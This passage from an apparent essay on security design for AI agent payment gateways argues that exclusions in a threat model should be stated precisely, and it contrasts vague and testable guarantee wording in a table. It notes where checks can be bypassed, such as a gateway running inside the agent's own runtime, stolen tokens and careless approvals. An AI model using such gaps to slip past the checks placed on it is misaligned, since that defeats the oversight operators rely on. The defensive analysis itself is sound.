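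A skeptic might object that lists like this let designers exclude whatever attacks they failed to stop, then dismiss complaints as out of scope. RFC 3552 requires a reason for each exclusion, but the requirement doesn't prevent this, because the reason can be true even when the exclusion makes the design useless.

Leaving out the list wouldn't make the design stronger, though. A gateway is just as vulnerable to copied keys if its designers don't mention them, and its users may find out only after a theft. The objection is still a good reason to examine each exclusion closely.

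The cases also differ in how often the attack happens in practice. Few companies need to worry about someone physically opening a security chip. Stolen tokens and careless approvals are much more common. Designers may have good reasons to exclude a common attack, but then they need to be especially careful about the damage figure and the responsible party.

An exclusion can leave the main claim with little value, which is easiest to see when both are in one sentence. "Attackers can't copy the key unless they physically break into the chip" is still a useful promise. "Nobody can bypass the check unless they compromise the host it runs on" is a weak promise if the check runs inside the agent's own runtime. Fatmi could reserve the word "non-bypassable" for deployments where the tools themselves reject requests without a signed permission.

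The remaining problem may also have no owner. Microsoft handles this well by naming other layers and suggesting particular products. Muruaga leaves checks on arguments to "complementary mechanisms", so a company that installed only that gateway might have nobody checking payees. The owner also has to be able to act, and the operator of an outside tool server can't fix a bypass in the Agent Identity Protocol without being told about it.

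If an exclusion does badly on any of these points, the designers can build a defense, narrow the claim or find an owner. The invoice agent's third non-goal has an owner and doesn't contradict the stated guarantees, but forged invoices are an ordinary kind of fraud. The company should probably hold every first payment to a new bank account until someone calls the supplier on a known number. That would catch many forgeries, so the statement would need to exclude only the rest.

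### Poor and improved wording

| Poor wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|
| The gateway verifies intent. | The gateway checks that each payment is within limits the finance manager set. It does not check whether she wants the payment. |
| Stolen tokens are out of scope. | Anyone with a copy of a token can make payments for up to ten minutes. The daily cap limits the loss to $20,000, or $40,000 across midnight. |
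| We assume a trusted host. | Hostile code in the runtime can request any payment the policy allows. The platform team is responsible for keeping it out. |
| The system intercepts every action. | The gateway checks every payment from the agent's account, because the payment service accepts orders only from the gateway. |
| A person approves all risky payments. | Someone with the finance manager's passkey approves each payment to a new account. The gateway treats a careless approval as valid. |

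The improved versions are longer and less impressive, but the company can test most of them. An auditor can check the first by requesting a payment of $5,001 and seeing whether the gateway refuses it, but has no such test for "verifies intent".
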